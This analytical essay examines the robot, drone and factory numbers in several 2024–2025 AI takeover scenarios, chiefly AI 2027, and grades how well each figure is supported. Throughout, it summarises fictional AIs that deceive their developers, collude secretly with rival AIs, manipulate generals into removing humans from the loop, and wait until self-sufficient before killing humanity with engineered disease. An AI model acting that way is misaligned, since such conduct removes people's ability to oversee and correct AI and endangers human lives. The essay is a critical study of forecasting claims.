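# Robot armies, drones and automated factories in the AI takeover scenarios of 2024 and 2025

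## What the scenarios are and how to grade a figure in them

An AI takeover is an event in which an AI system, or several acting together, gains control of the world against human wishes. People who worried about this long argued in general terms, but in 2024 and 2025 several authors wrote scenario forecasts, which are dated stories of how AI might develop. These are written to be plausible, and each is often meant as one likely path among many. They are mostly about hacking, research and persuasion, but the plots also come to involve physical work and combat, for which the authors introduce robots, drones and automated factories, often with a number attached. Some of these numbers were calculated and others are only narrative detail, and a reader can seldom tell which at a glance.

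### Five texts and what their authors claim for them

The oldest scenario is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a 165-page series of essays by a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an investment firm. It argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, will probably arrive by 2030, and that the United States must get there before China. The robot armies in it mostly belong to rival states, and loss of control to the AI itself is a secondary worry. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), warned that the essay relies heavily on speculation and projection. Aschenbrenner also means it as a forecast. In the last chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he calls it the "single most likely scenario" for the rest of the decade, though he is almost certain that important parts are wrong.

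*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (Clymer, February 2025) describes an AI called U3 that provokes a war between the United States and China, releases an engineered pandemic and builds its own industry in the ruins. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, says the story is "not a prediction" but not pure fantasy either, and expects real progress to be slower. The pandemic in the story breaks out in June 2026. That month passed without one, which is evidence against the story's dates but is little evidence for or against its mechanism.

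Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future*, also from early 2025, extends current trends to 2040. It is deliberately specific because Laine considers a concrete guess more useful than a safe generality. No AI seizes power in it, but AI systems come to make nearly all the decisions while people keep their positions and their shares. It is a takeover scenario only loosely, but it keeps a running count of robots.

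*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) makes the most ambitious claim: "Our goal is predictive accuracy." The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, scrapped it and did it again, ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. It has two endings, a "race" in which humans lose control and a "slowdown" in which they keep it. Its dates, including those attached to robot figures, are earlier than most of the team expected. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text for style, suggests in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that roughly four in five of the futures the team imagines go more slowly. The team explained in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year for human-level AI, and that their medians were somewhat later.

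The last scenario comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of its three parts is a story about an AI named Sable. They write in the book's online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, that the story "isn't a prediction" and that a longer book would have had several stories.

An author's stated confidence in a whole scenario can be higher than their confidence in its robots. *AI 2027* says that its forecast up to the end of 2026 draws heavily on extending straight lines for computing power, algorithms and test scores, and that everything later is less grounded. By October 2027 in the story, it compares forecasting to guessing the moves of a much better chess player. Its robot factories open later still, in 2028. Clymer stops halfway to say that the guesses to come are "probably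 wildly off", and the first robots appear a few paragraphs later. Aschenbrenner expects the great industrial changes in the 2030s, a decade he calls "a story for another time".

### Why an AI needs hands

An AI system runs on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts. Making the spare parts requires mines, refineries and chip plants. An AI that got rid of people without replacing their labour would soon lose its hardware, so it needs either people or machines to do the work.

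In these scenarios, the AIs work through people before they have robots. Aschenbrenner, in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligent systems could overthrow a government "even without robots" by hacking armies and elections, persuading generals, or paying strangers in bitcoin to carry out tasks. He cites as a precedent Cortés, who conquered an empire of several million with about 500 Spaniards. The comparison is shaky because the Spaniards had physical bodies and thousands of local allies. In Clymer's story, laboratory workers who believe they have joined an exciting start-up take orders through earbuds and film what they see with a headset. The AI in *AI 2027* uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to direct displaced office workers as they build its first factories in special economic zones (SEZs), where the government has waived the usual rules.

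An AI is self-sufficient when it has enough machines to maintain itself and grow without any human labour. Until then it needs human helpers, who can refuse, tell others or die. Alexander writes that an AI with goals its makers did not intend could move against humans once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. But in Clymer's scenario, the AI U3 attacks before it is self-sufficient, then depends on vaccinated recruits for years, until robots outnumber human labourers.

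Any robot count depends a good deal on whether the AI waits or strikes early. If it waits, it needs an industrial base that can replace the human one, and must build it in full view. If it strikes early, it can start with hidden depots and some loyal people, but it has to win a war with only those resources and then keep the chips running with whatever labour is left.

In these stories, machines fight, keep industry running, and guard or hunt people. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner expects "roboarmies and autonomous drone swarms", and in Clymer's story drones crash into the cockpits of reconnaissance planes. A drone is an uncrewed aircraft, whether flown remotely or by itself, and a swarm is many drones that coordinate without a pilot for each. The industrial machines range from excavators to the tools in a chip plant. Aschenbrenner also fears a robotic police force that would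 never disobey a dictator. In Clymer's story, soldiers pry open attics to collect survivors, and it is unclear whether the soldiers are recruits or machines.

A count of machines that is high enough for one of these jobs may be useless for another. For example, a single-use attack drone cannot do factory work, and a welding arm bolted to the floor cannot patrol a street.

### Counting machines

The stock of robots is the number in existence, and the flow is the number produced per month or year. If a hypothetical plant makes 1,000 robots every month, the stock after three years is 36,000, minus any that have broken down.

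If output grows, the quantity to ask for is the doubling time, *T*, the time that output takes to double. A plant that starts at *F* robots a month makes *F* × 2^(*t*/*T*) a month after *t* months of steady growth, and by then it has built *F* × *T* / ln 2 × (2^(*t*/*T*) − 1) in all. For the invented plant, three years of growth work out as follows:

| Doubling time | Output per month after three years | Total built |
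|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1,000 | 36,000 |
| 12 months | 8,000 | about 121,000 |
| 6 months | 64,000 | about 545,000 |

The three plants look the same on opening day. Nearly all of the later difference between them comes from the assumed growth rate, so a scenario's doubling time usually deserves more scrutiny than its headline count.

Economists apply the same measure to whole economies. Aschenbrenner includes a table, based on work by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the world economy took 860 years to double in the farming era and 15 years in the industrial era. He then suggests that superintelligence could bring growth of 30% a year "and beyond, quite possibly multiple doublings a year". An economy growing 30% a year doubles in 2.6 years and is about 14 times larger after a decade, while one that doubles twice a year is about a million times larger after a decade.

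Aschenbrenner's mechanism is an industrial explosion, in which physical production accelerates rapidly once robots and factories can make more robots and factories. Today a firm that keeps adding factories runs short of workers, and each new machine yields less than the one before. Aschenbrenner argues that if robots supply the labour, the workforce grows along with the factories, which removes this limit. He accepts that regulation and public resistance could slow the explosion, and that robotics might delay it by a few years.

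Depending on what counts as a robot, "a million robots" could mean a workforce the size of a small country's or a few truckloads of tiny aircraft. In the broad sense, a robot is any machine that acts physically under computer control, including vehicles, drones and automated machine tools. A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human shape, meant to do human manual work. A warehouse with 200 self-driving carts, 40 mechanical arms and 10 stock-checking drones has 250 robots in the broad sense but no humanoids. *AI 2027* uses the broad sense when it describes factories producing "a variety of robots". Aschenbrenner writes of millions or billions of mouse-sized autonomous drones. Laine begins by counting humanoids and later switches to human-worker equivalents, because a robot can work longer hours than a person.

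### Four grades of support

Suppose an author puts the number of robots at about half a million after three years. The figure's grade depends on what the author offers to support it. All the examples below are invented.

| Grade | What the author gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Modelled | A calculation from stated inputs | "The plant starts at 1,000 a month and doubles its output every six months, which makes about 545,000." |
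| Anchored | A tie to a real comparison | "A carmaker went from an empty field to half a million vehicles in three years, and a robot is no harder to build than a car." |
| Argued | Reasons only | "The AI managers never sleep and the state has waived all permits, so half a million robots come off the lines." |
| Asserted | Nothing | "By the third year half a million robots patrolled the coast." |

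Each figure is graded separately, so one text can contain all four grades. Argued figures are easy to overrate. Managers that never sleep and waived permits are good reasons to expect more robots, but they are as consistent with 50,000 robots as with five million. An anchored figure depends on its reference class, the set of past cases that the author uses to judge how likely or how fast the new one is. Someone who picks wartime aircraft plants will get a shorter timeline than someone who picks new car models, and may have no argument for the choice.

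A modelled figure can still be wrong. The 545,000 in the table drops to 121,000 if output doubles every twelve months instead of six, and if the author guessed the six months, the result is no more reliable than that guess. But modelling the figure lets a critic find the input and dispute it.

An asserted figure can still turn out right, because the author may know the field well and leave out the working, or may be lucky. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. The *AI 2027* team credits it with foreseeing AI that reasons step by step, American controls on chip exports and training runs that cost $100 million, all more than a year before ChatGPT. Alexander also notes that the export controls came in late 2022, not mid-2024 as predicted, and that an expected rise in AI-generated propaganda failed to appear. The record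 is respectable for a story, but its successes concern software, chips and money, not how fast a factory can grow.

### What a scenario is evidence of

A scenario is evidence of what its authors find plausible, but it adds no observation of the future. Vivid detail makes a story easier to believe but less likely to come true exactly as told. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this about their own scenario, writing that each choice may seem reasonable alone, but only a few are enough to make the whole path very unlikely. If a story has ten independent turns, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

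They reply that the outcome can be easier to predict than the route, because many routes lead to the same outcome. On that view, the details are replaceable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how its own 40-minute video retelling cut or simplified plot points and gave Sable abilities closer to those of existing systems.

Critics find this too convenient. The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for offering parables and a long piece of fiction where a reader would expect evidence. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled, including whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

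The many-routes reply is fair for the parts of a story that vary from route to route, such as which company builds the AI or which official it deceives. It is much weaker for the machines. Any route on which an AI ends up doing without people requires it to become self-sufficient, so an error about how long that takes affects all of those routes. If it takes thirty years rather than three to build robots that can run the mines, power stations and chip plants, the AI needs human labour for another twenty-seven years, however the story began.

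## AI 2027 and its million robots a month

The robots in *AI 2027* are there mainly to make the AI self-sufficient. Kokotajlo said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025 that the date that matters for the plot is when factories and robots would keep going even if every human died. The story's more exotic inventions, such as nanobots, could take another hundred years without changing the outcome.

The two endings diverge in late 2027, when a fictional American company called OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using an AI that may be working against it. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about two months behind.

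### The race ending

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps going, and by December 2027 it has a superintelligence called Agent-5. AI 2027 says Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup straight away, but it waits because people could still switch it off and still lead in physical power, including nuclear weapons.

In AI 2027, the United States and China both set up networks of special economic zones in 2028. Some of the new factories make consumer goods and some make weapons, but most of the capacity goes into expanding production. Output reaches a million robots a month by the end of 2028, apparently for the two countries combined. AI 2027 also says that the zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster while it can trade with the human economy.

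The small drones appear in 2029. Insect-sized ones can poison infantry before anyone notices them, and flocks of bird-sized ones hunt the insect-sized ones. The two countries never use them on each other, because their AIs negotiate a peace and hand power to a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the AIs' own goals. By late 2029 the zones are overcrowded, so new ones open around the world, and "armies of drones" leave them to do industrial work, mostly towards space travel. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases engineered diseases that kill almost everyone, and drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

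The machines do very little of the killing. The AI Futures Project, the Berkeley non-profit behind the scenario, writes in its summary that the AI releases the disease once "a sufficient number of robots" exist, but does not give the number. Based on Kokotajlo's explanation, there must be enough robots to make the AI self-sufficient, so the million a month are best read as a workforce that includes some weapons.

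### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down the suspect AI and rebuilds from a weaker model that people can monitor. The two governments announce their zones in February 2028, and AI 2027 projects a million robots a month by the middle of the year, about six months earlier than in the race ending. It does not explain why the more cautious company should be faster. OpenBrain's best model in February, Safer-3, is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, but superintelligence does not arrive until April, four months later than in the race ending.

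The later chapters never confirm that production reached the projected level. They report that the zones are running in May and that the number of robots and factories is still growing exponentially in October.

By May most of the new robots work in factories and on building sites, but many are weapons, including a wide range of drones and missiles. The Pentagon has first claim on them. The robot army is "much smaller than human armies", though its technology is far more advanced. The United States and China each have more than a million people on active duty, so "much smaller" implies a few hundred thousand machines at most, some of which may be single-use missiles.

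The new robots match or exceed human dexterity for most kinds of movement. Large AIs in data centres control them over the internet, and when the connection fails, the robots switch to a smaller on-board AI that can do most simple jobs. That would be a serious weakness in a war with heavy jamming. But in July the two sides agree to a treaty, and the arms build-up slows.

Drones reappear at the end of the scenario, around 2030, when pro-democracy protests spread through China. The country's AI systems sabotage attempts to suppress them, and a "bloodless, and drone-assisted coup" leads to elections. AI 2027 doesn't specify how many drones take part or what they do. DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, seems to carry out most of the coup. In July 2028 it had been willing to let China's government fall in return for a few per cent more of the resources of space.

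### From 100,000 to a million

The only arithmetic behind the million is in the slowdown ending. The United States builds about one million cars a month. OpenBrain could buy a tenth of the car plants and convert them, which would give:

1,000,000 cars a month × 10% of plants × 1 robot per car = 100,000 robots a month

OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then, so it could buy the plants with less than one per cent of its shares, worth under $100 billion.

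Two sentences later, AI 2027 projects a million robots a month. It gives no further calculation for this figure, only a footnote. There it concedes that no assembly lines in history have been converted this fast, but calls the speed plausible because superintelligences would direct the whole process. The AIs would tell workers where each piece goes through video calls on their phones, while also talking to every supplier and tracking every delivery.

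The footnote also cites Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who has said that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about 10% of the usual time. AI 2027 supposes that the almost one million superintelligences in its story are as far above Musk as he is above an ordinary construction manager. It takes Huang's statement "with a massive grain of salt" and would otherwise project much faster growth.

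These points all concern the speed of conversion. Even if OpenBrain converted a tenth of the plants overnight, it would make only 100,000 robots a month by AI 2027's calculation. Better managers would reach that rate sooner, but to get ten times the output they would also need more plants, smaller products or much faster work, and AI 2027 does not specify which in its footnote.

The data centre is also a poor comparison for a factory. Its builders install equipment that other firms have already made, and they do it once. A million robots a month is about 33,000 every day, and the makers of motors, gearboxes and sensors have to grow at the same pace. AI 2027 does not say how far it discounts Huang's figure, so readers cannot derive its figure from his.

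Scott Alexander gave a different derivation on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The fastest conversion the team could find was the American switch to bombers in the Second World War, which took about three years from the first decision to producing a bomber every hour. He called the process "kind of a comedy of errors" and reasoned that an AI that avoided such mistakes, backed by a government in a hurry, might be three times as fast and take one year. Patel objected that bombers of the time were much simpler than humanoid robots, and Alexander answered that bomber factories were also much simpler than today's car factories.

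The wartime conversion is a better comparison than the data centre, since it at least concerns factories, but estimates of the speed-up vary. Alexander's factor of three matches the race ending, where about twelve months pass between superintelligence and a million robots a month. The scenario's appendix on robot growth estimates that conversion would be "about 5x faster" than in wartime, which would shorten three years to about seven months. The slowdown ending allows only four or five months, or roughly eight times the wartime speed. Both endings rely on the same appendix text, although the race ending takes more than twice as long. AI 2027 describes the factor of five as a reasonable guess that is very uncertain.

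The wartime case also provides only a timescale. One bomber an hour is about 700 a month, so the figure of a million robots a month must have another basis.

Alexander also has doubts. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he accepts that the three-year wartime pivot is perhaps the right analogy but is sceptical that superintelligence could do it in one year. He adds that the other forecasters have done their homework and that he has only "vague heuristics" to set against their research.

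### What could fill the gap

Alexander refers readers to a separate essay, Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?*, for the calculation of how many robots could be built and when. A car weighs about 1,500 kg and a humanoid robot about 80 kg. Todd assumes that a converted car plant would produce half its former output by weight, so it would build 1,500 ÷ 80 × 0.5, or about 9.4, robots for each car it used to make. At that rate, converting a tenth of American car plants would yield about 940,000 robots a month.

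This closes the gap almost exactly and may well be the missing step. But the scenario's own calculation counts one robot per car, and the weight argument works only if the machines are light. At Todd's efficiency, a tenth of the plants could make a million units a month only if the average machine weighed no more than 75 kg. The million in *AI 2027* includes "general-purpose humanoids, autonomous vehicles, specialized assembly line equipment", and according to another note, many of the new robots are really machine tools that cannot move. If one in ten were a vehicle as heavy as a car, the vehicles alone would match the converted plants' entire former output. If half were bird-sized drones, weight would hardly matter. Denain and Rivière (2026) avoid this problem in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* by estimating humanoids, four-legged robots, arms, wheeled robots and drones separately.

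Weight is only a rough guide to how hard a robot is to build. In *Once robots can do physical jobs*, an online discussion of Todd's estimate, several readers pointed out that a humanoid has many more joints and motors for its size than a car, and needs more machine time per kilogram. One suggested doubling the processing, which Todd agreed was reasonable and which would cut the 940,000 to 470,000. Todd also passed on a warning that the batteries for a billion humanoids a year would need ten times the world's present lithium production. By the same proportion, a million a month would need about 12% of present production, which would be difficult but not impossible for a new industry to obtain in a few months.

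OpenBrain could also convert more plants. Converting every car plant in the United States, at one robot per car, would yield a million robots a month but leave the country making no cars. Alexander seems to have had something like this in mind in the interview, when he talked of buying all the American car factories except Tesla's and noted that OpenAI was already worth more than those companies combined. The scenario's appendix puts the output of Tesla's Shanghai plant at 750,000 vehicles a year, or 62,500 a month, so making a million robots a month at that rate would take sixteen such plants. OpenBrain could also use foreign factories. Todd puts world production at about 90 million cars a year, so converting a tenth of that capacity at one robot per car would yield about 750,000 robots a month.

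Getting more out of each plant looks less promising over a few months. The factories in the slowdown ending run round the clock by June, but adding a third eight-hour shift to a plant that already works two raises its output by only 50%. New plants would open too late. Todd notes that Tesla can build one in about two years, and even at five times that speed, a plant begun in February would open in July. The robots' own labour adds little at first, since an economy that doubles in a year grows by only about 30% in four and a half months.

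American car plants could still produce a million robots a month if a quarter of them converted and each made four robots in place of every car. Neither number is outlandish if most of the robots are much lighter than cars. The mid-2028 date seems much harder to defend, because it leaves only a few months for the conversion.

People who accept the premise of superintelligent managers can also arrive at estimates far above a million robots a month. Todd thinks converted car plants worldwide might make a billion robots a year, or about 83 million a month, within five years, even without help from AI. One reader in the discussion guessed that superintelligence could reach that rate in about one year. The premise is compatible with both a million and 83 million a month, so it gives little reason to choose a million.

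### Who builds them, and why the armed forces agree

People build the first robots. Alexander expects the early conversions to happen in existing car plants in an ordinary city, with human staff and perhaps a special zone covering a few blocks of Detroit. Later zones could go in deserts, with workers bused in. He compares this to the wartime plants built in the middle of nowhere along with housing for their workers. In the slowdown ending, AIs watch every factory worker through cameras and explain how to install each piece, and the factories are still recruiting in June 2028.

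AI 2027 never dates the point at which robots take over this work. In the race ending, it must fall between the hiring of 2028 and late 2029, when most people only pretend to do their jobs and a few make a living by finding old equipment to sell for scrap. In the interview, Kokotajlo estimated that getting from the first superintelligences to an economy that no longer needs people would take about a year, though he allowed that it might take several. Patel guessed around 2040. Kokotajlo described the disagreement as ten years instead of one and said they agreed on the core model, in which the AI has to learn by building things and seeing what fails.

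Kokotajlo and Patel differ on how much of that learning a superintelligence can skip. Kokotajlo argues that a million fast-thinking AIs would learn more from each experiment than the best human could, and that several companies already make humanoid robots. Patel argues that an advance in one technology often depends on advances in many others, so a superintelligence asked to cure cancer in the 1960s might first have had to develop forty years' worth of improvements in computer chips. His objection is stronger against nanobots than against ordinary robots, whose parts mostly exist. But a self-sufficient AI would also have to make its own chips, which a converted car plant can't do.

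Each side's armed forces accept the machines because they fear the other side's. In the race ending, Agent-5 tells American commanders that China is building new drones, robots and missiles and might use AI to attempt a nuclear first strike. It promises weapons that could resist anything China can produce within a few months, and it beats every other strategist in wargames. The generals dislike taking humans out of the loop but do it anyway. Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing. By this time, the AIs advising the two sides have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans.

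Agent-5 does not need superhuman persuasion for this. AI 2027 says the story would work as it stands if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point in its summary, that the humans wanted wide deployment anyway. In his blog post, Alexander adds an economic motive. If full automation means growth of 50% a year and half-hearted automation means 25%, he argues, a government that holds back for more than a year or so falls badly behind. After three years at those rates, the fully automated economy is about 1.7 times the size of the other.

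This part of the story is well argued because its people act as rivals in arms races usually do, and it does not depend on any particular number of robots. AI 2027's appendix on power grabs warns that when a robot army becomes stronger than the human one, whoever controls the AIs that run it holds hard power, and human soldiers can no longer stop an order by refusing it. One remedy the appendix suggests is testing military AIs extensively to make sure that they will not help with a coup.

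### The missing numbers

*AI 2027* gives a number for combat machines only once, in a footnote. Agent-5 might offer undersea drones that find and follow enemy nuclear submarines, ready to attack them all at once. "Perhaps a few thousand" would be needed, but *AI 2027* does not say whether anyone builds that many. The same footnote describes small exploding drones that need no radio signal and that a few spies could smuggle close to data centres and military bases "in large numbers", but it gives no figure.

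AI 2027 is just as vague about the military share of production. In the race ending, most capacity goes to building more capacity, and the rest is split between weapons and consumer goods. If robots are divided the same way, fewer than half a million a month are for war, possibly far fewer. The two armies never fight, so there are no combat losses, and AI 2027 gives no rate at which robots wear out.

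AI 2027 also doesn't give the number of robots that exist when Consensus-1 attacks. If output stays at a million a month from the end of 2028 to the middle of 2030, the total is 18 million. It is about 32 million if output doubles every twelve months, and about 61 million if it doubles every six. Todd notes that billions of people do physical work. Even if each of 32 million robots worked round the clock and replaced four people, they would do the work of about 130 million. That might be enough for an AI that needs power stations and chip plants but no farms or hospitals. It is harder to reconcile with a robot economy that has filled large parts of the ocean, unless later robots are far more productive than the first ones or growth is much faster than the stated doubling time implies.

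On the four grades, the figures come out like this:

| Figure | Ending and date | Grade | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 robots a month | Slowdown, from February 2028 | Modelled | US car output and a tenth of the plants, at an unexplained one robot per car |
| A million a month | Slowdown, mid-2028 | Argued | Superintelligent managers, and a data centre built quickly |
| A million a month | Race, end of 2028 | Date anchored, quantity argued | Wartime conversion, sped up by a guess |
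| Conversion five times faster than in wartime | Both | Argued | The authors' judgement of the bottlenecks |
| A few thousand submarine-hunting drones | Race, 2028 | Asserted | None |
| A robot army "much smaller than human armies" | Slowdown, May 2028 | Asserted | None |
| Drone swarms, and drones that kill survivors | Race, 2029 and 2030 | Asserted, without a number | None |

### Exercises and revisions

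*AI 2027* drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs through an imagined crisis. These exercises may not offer a further test of the scenario. Sentient Futures, a group concerned with how AI will affect animals, ran the *AI 2027* exercise once unchanged and then adapted it. In its version, players took the roles of governments, AI companies, food producers and funders. They started from a scenario the organisers had written and negotiated in character for four rounds over three hours.

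A game like this can show that someone playing a general will hand weapons to an AI when a rival seems about to do the same, which lends some support to the claims about why armies and governments go along. It cannot show how fast a car plant can switch to robots, because somebody has to supply that rate beforehand or make a ruling during play, so the exercises do not support the claims about robot output. *AI 2027* credits them with forcing the team to be concrete and with a better sense of "the strategic landscape", and reports no robot figure from any of them.

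The team's written research has a similar gap, since none of its five supplements is about robots. They cover computing power, timelines, the speed of AI progress, AI goals and security, and Alexander says they turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution. For robots, the team offers its short appendix and recommends a few pages on the industrial explosion by the research group Forethought. Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for AI, complained that the forecast did not seem "grounded in scientific evidence", according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times. Farhadi was talking about AI progress, on which the team had done a good deal of modelling, but his criticism applies better to the robots. Kokotajlo admitted in the same article that he was unsure what life would look like in 2030.

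AI 2027's robot figures do not appear to have changed. In August 2026 the online text still gave a million robots a month and a doubling time of about a year. The authors' note of November 2025 concerns only when human-level AI will arrive. But a later arrival would delay the whole robot build-up, because production reaches a million a month about a year after superintelligences first seek robots. Luisa Rodriguez, who later interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, reports that he still expects superintelligent systems to turn car factories over to robots and create a robot economy "in months".

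## Robots and drones in the other scenarios

In *AI 2027*, two governments that fear each other have the robots built, and the AIs end up with them. Aschenbrenner and Laine also have states and companies build the machines for their own reasons. Clymer's AI has almost no machines when it attacks and relies on human recruits instead. Yudkowsky and Soares combine the two plots. The number of robots a story needs depends mostly on which of these plots the author chose.

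### Aschenbrenner's "millions or billions"

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a country with superintelligence could disarm a nuclear rival without taking many casualties. Better sensors would find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers. "Millions or billions" of mouse-sized drones would slip behind enemy lines, sabotage the weapons and attack the people who command them. Robot factories could also build thousands of interceptors for every missile the rival has.

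Aschenbrenner gives no calculation for the number of drones, and the top of his range is a thousand times the bottom. The task does little to narrow that range. If the rival had 1,000 silos, submarines, bomber bases and command posts, a million drones would allow 1,000 for each target, and a billion would allow a million. To choose between them, a planner would need to know how far a drone can travel, how many would get lost or caught, and how much damage one can do, but he provides none of this information.

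Weight doesn't rule out a billion drones. If a drone weighs 20 grams, about as much as a house mouse, a million weigh 20 tonnes and a billion weigh 20,000 tonnes. At the 1,500 kg that Todd assumes for a car, a billion drones weigh as much as 13,000 cars, which American plants make in about ten hours. The hard part would be fitting a motor, a battery, sensors and a computer into 20 grams. The low total weight is also no reason to expect a billion drones rather than a million.

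The jobs he gives some of his other machines do imply how many would be needed. He imagines mosquito-sized drones, each carrying poison, that could kill every member of an enemy nation. That would take at least one drone per person, or 1.4 billion for China. He also expects that the first superintelligences might use "more limited" swarms to threaten every opposing leader and official, and their families. If there were 10,000 such officials with three relatives each, 40,000 drones might be enough. A dictator's robot police would number in the millions, and one for every thousand Chinese citizens would be 1.4 million. He also mentions millions of missile interceptors, which is the total if "thousands" are needed for each missile and a rival has 1,000 missiles.

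Most of his figures are about the right size for their tasks, but all of them count as asserted. He estimates what a task would take, but never how many machines a country could build by a given date.

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that better machines win wars is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The Iraqis also had plenty of time to dig in, and an attacker would normally want three to five times as many troops as a dug-in defender. Yet the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, stealth, sensors and tank sights. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could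 be just as decisive.

The Gulf War is real evidence for Aschenbrenner's claim that a technological lead can decide a war. But the American wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the side with the better technology eventually withdrew, suggest a different conclusion. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and Aschenbrenner leaves out the five weeks of air attack that came before the ground war. The Gulf War doesn't support his drone count either. The coalition won with about as many tanks as its enemy had, which suggests that a side with much better machines needs fewer of them.

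His second example is Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies intercepted "99%". The other three would have made the defence a failure if they had carried nuclear warheads, which may be why he wants thousands of interceptors per missile.

The coalition had also spent years building its weapons and training people to use them. A research lead gives a country a military advantage only after its factories have built the new weapons. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an earlier chapter, Aschenbrenner allows that robots might cause "a few years of delay" while engineers solve the remaining software problems, run physical tests and start production. A rival two years behind could then have its own superintelligence before the leader's robot factories are running. The rival would face the same delay, so the leader would probably stay ahead, but the rival's nuclear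 missiles would still deter an attack in the meantime. Aschenbrenner considers this period dangerous because he expects countries to have a strong incentive to disable an enemy's data centres before the enemy can build missile defences or drone swarms.

### Factories across Nevada

Aschenbrenner used to think that robotics would hold AI back, but he changed his mind. He now thinks engineers have nearly solved the hardware and the remaining problem is software. Language models could learn from the internet, but there is no comparable store of data on robot movements. He expects hundreds of millions of automated researchers to find a way around this. AI would then replace the human managers in factories, and soon afterwards robots would replace the human workers.

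Situational Awareness illustrates the last stage with self-replicating robot factories "quickly covering all of the Nevada desert". Nevada has an area of about 286,000 square kilometres, so a factory complex of one square kilometre would have to double about 18 times to fill it. That would take about 48 years at 30% growth a year, the lower of the rates the paper suggests, and nine years at two doublings a year. Only the second rate could be called quick, and the paper's only argument for it is the general one that robots remove the shortage of labour.

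Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* asks what the robots would build the factories with. Other robots would have to mine and transport the materials, and those robots would have to come from factories made of the same materials. This circular dependence doesn't by itself rule out a robot economy, because today's economy has it too. Steelworks, for example, contain a lot of steel. A robot economy could also start with the mines, railways and smelters that people have already built. But it couldn't grow faster than its slowest essential part for long. A factory that could copy itself in six months would still have to wait for a copper mine that takes several years to open. Aschenbrenner mentions that regulation and public resistance could slow the factories, but he doesn't discuss mines.

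### Laine's running count

In Laine's story, the materials for the robot build-up come from Siberia, which Chinese companies in effect colonise and mine in the 2030s. The Russian government grows rich on their payments.

His robots start as household servants. In 2028 several start-ups have humanoids that basically work, but the hardware costs more than $50,000 each. OpenAI forms a partnership with one of the start-ups and begins deliveries the next year, at about the price of a cheap car. From then on, Laine gives a figure every year or two:

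| Year | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 15,000 | OpenAI household humanoids delivered |
| Late 2031 | 1 million a year | The same, by then half of the household market |
| 2033 | 40 million | Humanoids shipped by all makers |
| 2034 | 240 million | Human-worker equivalents shipped |
| 2035 | 1.1 billion | Human-worker equivalents shipped |
| 2036 | 3 billion | Human-worker equivalents in existence |
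| 2038 | 90 billion | The same |
| 2040 | 4.5 trillion | The same |

Laine counts robots through 2033 and worker equivalents after that, with each humanoid equal to two workers. He also switches from annual shipments to total stock after 2035. The two series don't quite match, since he puts the 2035 stock at about 1 billion but that year's shipments alone at 1.1 billion. He concedes that worker equivalents mean less by 2040, because the robots are by then doing work that no human ever did.

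Around 2031 in the story, robot capacity roughly quadruples each year, doubling about every six months. This rate fits the story's early figures. If production quadruples twice to reach 40 million in 2033, it starts at 2.5 million in 2031. By then, companies sell about two million household robots a year and several million others, not all of them humanoid.

He also gives reasons for the fourfold annual growth. AI designs the robots and does all the programming, but this only about doubles the speed of progress, because robots learn movement from data that other robots collect in real homes and warehouses. Manufacturers stick to a few humanoid models, since unit costs tend to fall as a company makes more of the same thing. The most advanced factories need no people by 2033, which speeds up growth again, although energy, land and regulation hold it back. These reasons are sensible, but they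 would fit growth of twofold or eightfold a year about as well as fourfold.

Laine gives much less support for the later figures. The stock rises from 1 billion in 2035 to 4.5 trillion in 2040, about 12 doublings in five years, or one every five months. In the last year it grows 7.5-fold. Resource shortages slow growth only in 2036, and he doesn't explain how the robots overcome them. If each robot draws 500 watts and does the work of two people, the robots of 2040 would need about 1,100 terawatts, close to sixty times the world's present energy use. The 2040 count is about 1,300 times today's human workforce, and manufacturing output is worth more than a thousand times what it was in 2025. These two figures agree, but they may both come from the same guess.

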